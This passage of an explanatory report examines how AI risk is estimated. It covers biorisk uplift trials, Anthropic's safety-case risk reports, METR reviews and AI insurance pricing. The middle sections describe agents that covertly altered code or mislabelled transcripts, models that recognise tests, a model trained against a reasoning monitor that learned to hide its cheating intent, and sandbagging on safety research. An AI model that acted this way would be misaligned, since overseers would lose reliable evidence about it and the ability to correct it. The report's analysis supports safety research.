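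Many of the 56 had asked for several materials, both right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about double the 21% from the original count. The success rate for an average novice may be lower, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND, found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice at this stage. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might still not find a large effect, since the other tasks might stop most people, but these improvements mean that nobody should use the 2025 result to argue that a 2026 model is safe.

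METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and quicker tests in between. It adds that this works only when a company can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, but it cannot do so for a model that people have already downloaded. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

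### What the forecasters expected

Trials measure how much AI helps a person in a laboratory, but people still have to judge how that help affects the chance of an epidemic. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

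| Situation | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI reaches certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the increase, which supports what Anthropic and OpenAI did later that year.

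Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Further testing found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters who are wrong by five years or more about when a capability will arrive may also be wrong about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities without a track record applies here.

A second survey tested some of the forecasters' judgement against a known outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before anyone had seen them:

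| Median prediction of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| "Superforecasters" with a good record on other questions | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst despite being the most familiar with the work. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, but the groups were small, so the gap between them could be partly due to chance.

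The same people's median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double their original estimate, because an attacker faces many obstacles besides laboratory work.

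The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Experts in the first put the risk at 1.5% once AI had certain abilities. Models passed the virology test soon afterwards, yet people in the second survey put the risk at only 0.3%. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, and the virology test covered only one of the abilities in question. But specialists also seem to have found the test less alarming once a model had passed it. Developers should be wary of tying a safeguard to such a forecast, because the forecasters may no longer stand by it once its conditions are met.

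Even the baseline is hard to check against history. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as human-caused. Many virologists suspect that an accident or a vaccine trial started the 1977 influenza pandemic, and the origin of covid-19 is still in dispute. One such event in eighty years would suggest a yearly rate of 1.25%, about four times the median forecast of 0.3%. However, if the true rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 21% chance of at least one event in that period. The middle half of the forecasts in the second survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the historical record cannot narrow it much.

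### Whether the tests overstate or understate the danger

Sceptics say that tests of knowledge exaggerate the danger because a lack of information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by doing the work. Reuel, Casper and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that showing an increase in risk requires both a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way of testing it. A high score on a virology test provides neither. The Active Site trial gave the sceptics their best evidence, since models that outscored virologists on written tests did not help more novices complete the core tasks.

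SecureBio's scientists think that people rely too heavily on this argument. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the routine skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so many people already have these skills.

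The trial's results partly support each side. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells, even without AI, which was far more than the researchers had expected. But very few completed all three core tasks, so learning individual skills quickly did not mean that novices could do the whole job.

The opposite criticism is that tests underestimate models because testers fail to draw out their full abilities, a problem researchers call weak *elicitation*. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. In the Active Site trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed it a photograph of their work. More practice might have helped them, although people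 who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells.

A larger gap in the evidence comes from testing novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A trial of novices cannot measure either effect. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but expects them to be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

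The little evidence from actual use also points to trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, all involving scientists. Such research can have innocent purposes, so the cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic is also more likely to notice people who ask sophisticated questions.

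On balance, the sceptics were right about novices using the AI of mid-2025, and developers should stop treating a high test score as a measure of risk. But the sceptics' argument gets weaker as models give better advice, and it was never strong for people with laboratory experience. Developers therefore have good reason to keep safeguards in place while researchers run the missing trials.

The most useful of these would repeat the Active Site tasks with current models and add a group of people with some laboratory training. It would also need to be considerably larger, because if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Developers should also say beforehand which results would lead them to tighten or relax their safeguards, because this will be harder to agree on once the results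 are known.

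## Anthropic's risk reports and the argument that a model is safe enough

Although a laboratory trial can measure how much an AI model helps a novice grow a virus, no trial can measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe by itself, because nobody could safely let it try. To judge the risk from *misaligned* models, whose aims or behaviour differ from what their developer intended, Anthropic writes an argument that its models are safe enough and publishes a redacted version.

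### How a safety case works

Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company claims that its dosing system is safe enough for hospital pharmacists to use. Its evidence is that the system got 2 answers wrong in 10,000, and that pharmacists caught 99 of the 100 errors that the company planted. The company argues that a wrong dose reaches a patient only if the system makes an error and the pharmacist misses the error, which should happen about twice in a million answers.

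A critic can then point to a specific flaw, such as that the pharmacists may have been unusually alert during the experiment, or may miss the same confusing cases that the system gets wrong. The claim also covers only the stated use. Parents at home would catch fewer errors, so the company would need a different argument for home use.

Safety cases spread in Britain after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in July 1988. The public inquiry recommended that offshore operators write safety cases, as British nuclear operators already did. Since the 1990s, a platform in British waters has needed a safety case that the regulator accepts, whereas Anthropic doesn't need anyone to accept its risk reports before it releases a model.

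Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. The writer of a safety case starts with the conclusion that an AI model is safe enough, and can support it without listing every route to harm or estimating how likely each one is. The reactor engineers instead started with things that could break and worked out the consequences. Touzet and colleagues recommend building the risk model first and using its results as evidence in the safety case.

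### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal.

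Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under its current policy. It concentrated on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic's own staff used most. A model that writes much of a company's code could, for example, tamper with the results of safety research or insert hidden flaws. Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. It made four claims about the model:

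| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| There was little reason to expect dangerous goals | Experience with earlier models; the incentives that training creates; the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model |
| The model had no consistent dangerous goals | Tests of its behaviour before release |
| It could not have undermined those tests | Its unreliability on complex tasks; tests of its ability to sabotage work and hide messages; practice at examining deliberately misaligned models |
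| It could do little complex work without visible reasoning | Its limited ability to reason unseen and to complete long software tasks |

Anthropic also cited its security controls and its monitoring of internal use, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed with the rating but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent, obvious failures but much weaker evidence against sabotage, which might stay hidden for months.

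Anthropic's argument had changed by its August *Risk Report* (2026), which concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Limited skill at long software tasks is no longer one of the main claims. The eight claims now cover the models' behaviour, Anthropic's safeguards, and whether the company has thought of enough routes to harm. One is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

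Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. It listed four ways it might be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Some harmful behaviour might also appear only in certain situations and be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

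None of these ratings is numerical. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary called the alignment risk "low" while the main text called it "very low". Without numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether "low" means ten times the risk of "very low" or only slightly more.

The wording of the claims is just as open to interpretation. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail to contain it is 5% × 40%, or 2%. Another reader might choose 0.5% and 70%, which gives 0.15%. Both readers accept everything Anthropic wrote, but the second estimate is about one-thirteenth of the first.

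### How confidence combines

Suppose a safety case needs five claims to be true, and its writer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

To be 99% sure of the whole case, the writer would have to be about 99.8% sure of each of its five claims (0.998⁵ ≈ 0.99). Few people can tell 95% confidence from 99.8% confidence in a claim about an AI model's goals.

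If the claims are not independent, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims always fail together, because the total chance of failure is then still 5%. It is 75% if no two ever fail together, because the five 5% chances of failure add up to 25%.

The remaining 5–25% is the chance that the argument is flawed, which is much larger than the chance of a catastrophe. A model could be safe even if one of the reasons for thinking so was wrong, but the writer could no longer use that argument to put the risk below 1%.

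Some of Anthropic's claims support one another instead of forming a chain. For example, it gives four separate reasons for thinking that unknown, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Suppose an observer begins by giving such misalignment a 10% chance. Each of four checks comes out clean 95% of the time if the model is fine and 50% of the time if it is not:

Four independent checks: the 10% falls to about 0.8%

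Four checks that always give the same result: it falls to about 5.5%

The second case resembles the shared power supply in the reactor study, because a model that can pass one check by recognising that it is a test may pass other checks in the same way. Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment. Its review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but Claude could share a blind spot with the models being assessed.

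### What tests of behaviour can show

Much of the evidence comes from *behavioural evaluations*, in which researchers put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues gave AI agents simulated high-stakes jobs, and some agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Such a failure proves that a model can misbehave in at least one setting, but a pass is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

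Models can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the best model scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at it.

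A model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, but if recognising the test changes its behaviour, the result is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in similar real situations should be 0.1%. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those because it was being tested, only the other 300 were informative, and the bound rises to 1%. The tester usually doesn't know which 300 those were.

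Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but training can make that reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a second model detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. This stopped some of the cheating, but the model also learned to cheat without revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

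A developer who looked only at the model's written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. The researchers saw the problem because they also checked the model's actions. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence when it reveals misbehaviour, but reasoning that shows no misbehaviour is poor evidence of good behaviour unless the developer can check it against the model's actions.

Checking a model's actions is difficult when it misbehaves by doing a job slightly badly. Anthropic calls this danger "diffuse sandbagging" and claims its safeguards would probably keep such behaviour from causing a catastrophe. That claim needs strong evidence, because a safety case that relies on research the model secretly did badly is weaker than it looks.

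A developer could look for sandbagging by giving a model matched tasks, describing half of them as safety research, and checking whether it does worse on that half. For example, the model might complete only 40% of the tasks described as safety research but 50% of the others.

The developer would need about 390 independent tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. Someone who read a few dozen results would probably notice nothing odd, especially since the model fails about half of the tasks anyway.

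### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Even an honest test can miss behaviour that is too rare to appear in a few thousand prompts but will appear among billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes a way to predict such behaviour. The same prompt can produce different answers, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful one. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, testers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

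The researchers convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample. To predict roughly the worst prompt among n, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ:

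ψ ≈ −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. These two points give a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −19.5, and the line through them gives the rest:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
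| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who asked each of the original 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers. According to the forecast, a million questions will probably include one that produces a dangerous answer about once in fifteen attempts, and users who find that question can share it.

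The researchers tested the method by forecasting from small samples and comparing the forecasts with results from larger ones. The forecasts covered several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, and extended to up to a thousand times as many prompts as the small samples contained. Most of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but if the forecast is 1 in 15, the true rate could still be 1 in 150.

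The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same mixture as the sample. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always gets past the safeguards. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such prompts, so the trick probably won't affect the line, but a million prompts would contain about ten that use it. Attackers look for such tricks, so the tricks are more common than a random sample would suggest.

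The method is harder to apply to sabotage. The probability that a model will write a particular sentence is easy to calculate, but an agent can sabotage a project in many different ways over thousands of steps. The method also cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the probabilities then describe its behaviour in tests rather than in real use.

### METR's estimate of how fast progress is accelerating

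Anthropic's reports also cover the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose track of what they are building. Data on this risk is easier to get because Anthropic can compare each model with the last. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

METR then spent eleven weeks checking, with access to internal test scores and to Anthropic's researchers. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

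| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of an index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same index, other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump could explain the public models alone, but that including the unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

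METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The two figures are more compatible than they look. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' work. If new ideas depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of new ideas, and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires ideas to arrive two to three times as fast, which means researchers must work four to nine times as fast. She thinks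 they may now need to work about ten times as fast, because the easiest ideas are found first.

METR also questioned how Anthropic's August report had described the acceleration. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure seemed plausibly higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was a defensible description of 1.97, but it left out the uncertainty, and the company's own policy applied at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

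As Cotra describes it, that threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe *or expect* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

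Including expectations in the threshold is sensible when measurements are this uncertain, because it lets the company act before the evidence is complete. If the threshold depended only on observation, Anthropic could have argued for months about whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1. But outsiders cannot easily check what a company expects, so under the same wording a less candid company could keep denying that it expected a speed-up until the measurements left no doubt.

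Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing the methods could worsen the risk METR was studying, but readers must still trust METR about the most important part. Anthropic could let a second evaluator study the same evidence in confidence and publish only whether it agreed.

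In this case, more access came with more redaction. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment claims for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not its data.

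### Who chooses the argument

The strongest argument for these reports is that Anthropic reveals things in them that it could have kept quiet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was sceptical at first but changed his mind for this reason. The August report disclosed, for example, that for eleven months filters against biological weapons had been off for some conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

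The same disclosure shows that a safety case can contain an error the company hasn't noticed. In February, Anthropic listed the filters among its safeguards and rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible", unaware that the filters were off for those conversations. The reasoning may have been sound, but one of the facts it relied on was partly wrong.

Reviewers can also correct a written argument. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in the February report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the survey too small and too crudely worded to show much about the risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the section in response.

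The main objection is that Anthropic chooses which claims to make, which evidence to include and how much doubt to mention in a report on its own product. A reviewer who checks each step may never ask about a danger that the company left out. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. In February it concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, partly because continuing to develop AI kept the company in a position to do good. The August report also contains Anthropic's revised thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

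Safety arguments have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to support that belief, and so missed the danger it should have uncovered.

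Anthropic has been more open about its doubts than the Nimrod's engineers were, and its outside reviewers have disagreed with it in public. But reviewers mostly respond to an argument Anthropic has already made. It would help to pay a separate team, with the same access to data, to write the strongest case that the model is *not* safe enough, and to publish both cases.

Anthropic could also state in advance what result would make it abandon each claim. For the claim about sandbagging, that might be a performance gap of a stated size between matched tasks that differ only in whether the developer describes them as safety research. Without such a commitment, the company can always revise its argument to fit a bad result.

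## Insurance for AI without a record of claims

An insurer has to set a price for a risk or turn the customer away, whereas Anthropic can call a risk "low" without putting a number on it. If the insurer's price is too low, it loses money. In late 2026, many insurers are refusing to cover AI risks, and the few that do cover them have almost no past claims to base their prices on.

### How an insurer sets a premium

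A premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + margin for uncertainty

Take a software company that supplies an AI booking agent to 50 hotels. Its insurer expects 4% of the hotels to make a claim in a year, at an average cost of $100,000:

Expected loss: 50 × 4% × $100,000 = $200,000

Sales, administration and legal work might cost another $100,000. The insurer then adds perhaps $100,000 in case the year is unlucky or the 4% estimate is wrong, which brings the premium to $400,000. Half of the premium would go to claims, which is within the usual target of 40–60% given in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

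Insurers charge a larger margin when they know less about a risk. Trout reports that cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the policy's maximum payout. Insurers told him that covering a leading AI developer against catastrophes would cost about 6–10%, and that few would offer more than a few hundred million dollars of cover. Most of that price probably reflects the insurers' uncertainty, because if half of an 8% rate were expected loss, they would be expecting to pay out in full about once in 25 years.

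### Why a clean record barely lowers the price

After a year without a claim, the software company asks for a discount. Actuaries handle such requests with a *credibility formula*, which averages the customer's own loss rate and a prior estimate:

new estimate = Z × own loss rate + (1 − Z) × prior loss rate

Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the size of the customer's own record, 50 hotel-years, and k is the size at which that record would count as much as the prior estimate. With k = 450:

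Z = 50/(50 + 450) = 0.1

new estimate = 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.6%

The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $180,000. This reduction is small but reasonable, because a company with a true rate of 4% would still have a 13% chance of no claims in 50 hotel-years. By the rule of three, the clean record rules out only rates above about 6%. Five claims in the year, a rate of 10%, would likewise raise the estimate only to 4.6%.

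The choice of k depends on how much customers really differ from one another. A value of 450 implies that nearly all such companies have true rates between roughly 2% and 6%, so one company's clean year is probably luck. If the insurer thought that they differed more, it might set k at 50, and the same clean year would halve the estimate to 2%. (This is the beta distribution from the first section again, with a = 18 and b = 432.)

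A car insurer can estimate both the prior rate and k from millions of other drivers. An AI insurer has to guess both, so nine-tenths of the estimate above comes from a guessed rate, and the weighting is itself a guess. The software company would need nine years without a claim to halve its estimate, and by then it would have replaced the agent several times.

Trends in public data do not settle the prior rate either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calculates that recorded AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the largest losses grew. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If claims became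 80% rarer but ten times as expensive, the expected loss would double.

### Who excludes AI and who covers it

Most business policies used to contain no terms about AI, so insurers covered its risks without charging for them. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026.

Insurers have since begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). A narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*,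 2025).

Lyons expects disputes over how broadly to read "arising out of". For example, if a shop assistant uses a chatbot to summarise the instructions for a shelf, and the shelf falls on a customer, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI.

Some insurers have asked for exclusions of their own. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the *Financial Times*, lists AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, whose proposed wording would exclude claims involving any use of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI.

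Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and that no state-licensed insurer offered replacement cover on the regulated market. That count does not show what share of businesses has lost cover. Many businesses may not know whether they are still covered, because most brokers' clients have not checked, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

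A small market sells the cover that other insurers are removing. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list 14 products, including these:

| Seller | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | A developer's guarantee to its customers that a model will perform as promised | Price depends on volume; a limit on each guarantee |
| Armilla, since April 2025 | Liability for model errors and failures of AI agents | Up to $25 million |
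| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), since July 2025 | AI agents' false statements, data leaks and infringement of intellectual property | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | AI liability of medium-sized companies | Backed by the Lloyd's of London market |

Leung and colleagues worked from public marketing, and the contracts may cover less. They found no published claims history for any of the products. They also cite a comparison of the products' coverage with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered *model drift*, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, though none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Journalists rarely write about a model that slowly gets worse, so drift is surely more common than it is among these incidents. Insurers may also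 prefer to cover drift because they can measure it.

### What sellers use instead of claims

AIUC has its own standard, AIUC-1. According to a promotional profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join, independent auditors check compliance with that standard, testers attack the agent, and underwriting depends on the results. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works at AIUC, calls test scores "quasi-actuarial data" and recommends repeating the tests while the policy is in force.

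Such tests suit Munich Re's kind of product best. If a developer guarantees that its model will make no more than a certain number of errors, the insurer can measure the model's error rate and estimate how likely it is to exceed that number. Liability is harder to insure this way. Suppose an audit finds that the booking agent gets 1 in 10,000 bookings wrong. If it handles a million bookings a year, about 100 will be wrong, but the audit does not show whether 2 or 20 of them will lead to claims, or whether a typical claim will cost $500 or $5 million. An insurer would learn that from past claims, which it does not have.

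An auditor with its own money at stake has good reason to be strict. However, AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are *managing general agents*, which write policies backed by other insurers. Their incentive to be strict depends on their share of the losses, which a buyer cannot easily find out.

### One fault, many claims

Insurance works by pooling risks. If 1,000 companies each have a 4% chance per year of a $1 million claim, and the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about 40 claims a year. It would get more than 60 only about one year in a thousand, so $60 million is nearly always enough to pay every claim.

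Now suppose all 1,000 companies build on the same AI model. Each has a 3% chance of a claim through its own fault, and there is a 1% chance that the shared model fails and every company has a claim. The average is still about 40 claims a year, but there are about 30 in an ordinary year and 1,000, costing $1 billion, in a year when the model fails. To be as safe as before, the insurer needs about 17 times as much money in reserve. If investors want a 10% return on that reserve, holding it costs about $100,000 a year per customer, on top of an expected loss of $40,000. Insuring more companies that use the model would only increase the losses when it fails.

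Even ten years of records would probably not reveal the problem. The chance of no shared failure in that time is 90%, and the insurer would then have 10,000 company-years with a loss rate of 3%. With k = 450, the credibility formula would give that record 96% of the weight and cut the estimate to about 3%. The formula treats each company-year as a separate piece of evidence, but a shared failure would affect many companies at once, so the record provides only ten separate observations of whether one occurs.

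Real customers use several models, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. It recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at these providers for now. That would protect the insurers but leave customers uninsured against a failure they can do little to prevent. The exclusion could also be hard to enforce, because showing whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault would require detailed logs. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers from one such failure.

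### What cyber and nuclear insurers did

Cyber insurance began in much the same way. About twenty years ago, insurers discovered that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses, sold separate policies with low limits, and expanded cover as claims came in.

This mostly worked. Trout notes that the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber claims that year came to only 32% of premiums. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, much as a faulty AI model might. Insurers coped partly because they had covered so little of the damage. They paid between $400 million and $1.5 billion, while losses in the United States alone ran to tens of billions. Waiting for claims also takes years, works only if the risk doesn't change too much in that time, and is useless for a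 catastrophe that may happen only once.

Nuclear insurers had to offer cover before they had a record of claims. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without insurance, and no single insurer would take on the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made cover compulsory, directed claims to the reactor operator, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share each policy. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a second layer of cover, to which every reactor operator contributes after a large accident at any reactor. The Act also caps total liability.

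The pool inspects each site and charges more for worse ones. Trout reports that its ratings agree reasonably well with those of the safety regulator. He also argues that the insurers judged the danger better than Rasmussen's team, because the 1981 premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The American record of one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years is proportionally closer to Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000. The premiums presumably included a large margin for uncertainty, so they are a poor measure of what the insurers believed.

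The nuclear scheme solves the problem of a loss too large for one insurer. It helps less when many policyholders have losses at once, which is less of a concern for reactors because a meltdown at one plant rarely damages another. But a fault in a leading AI model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day.

### Insurers as private regulators

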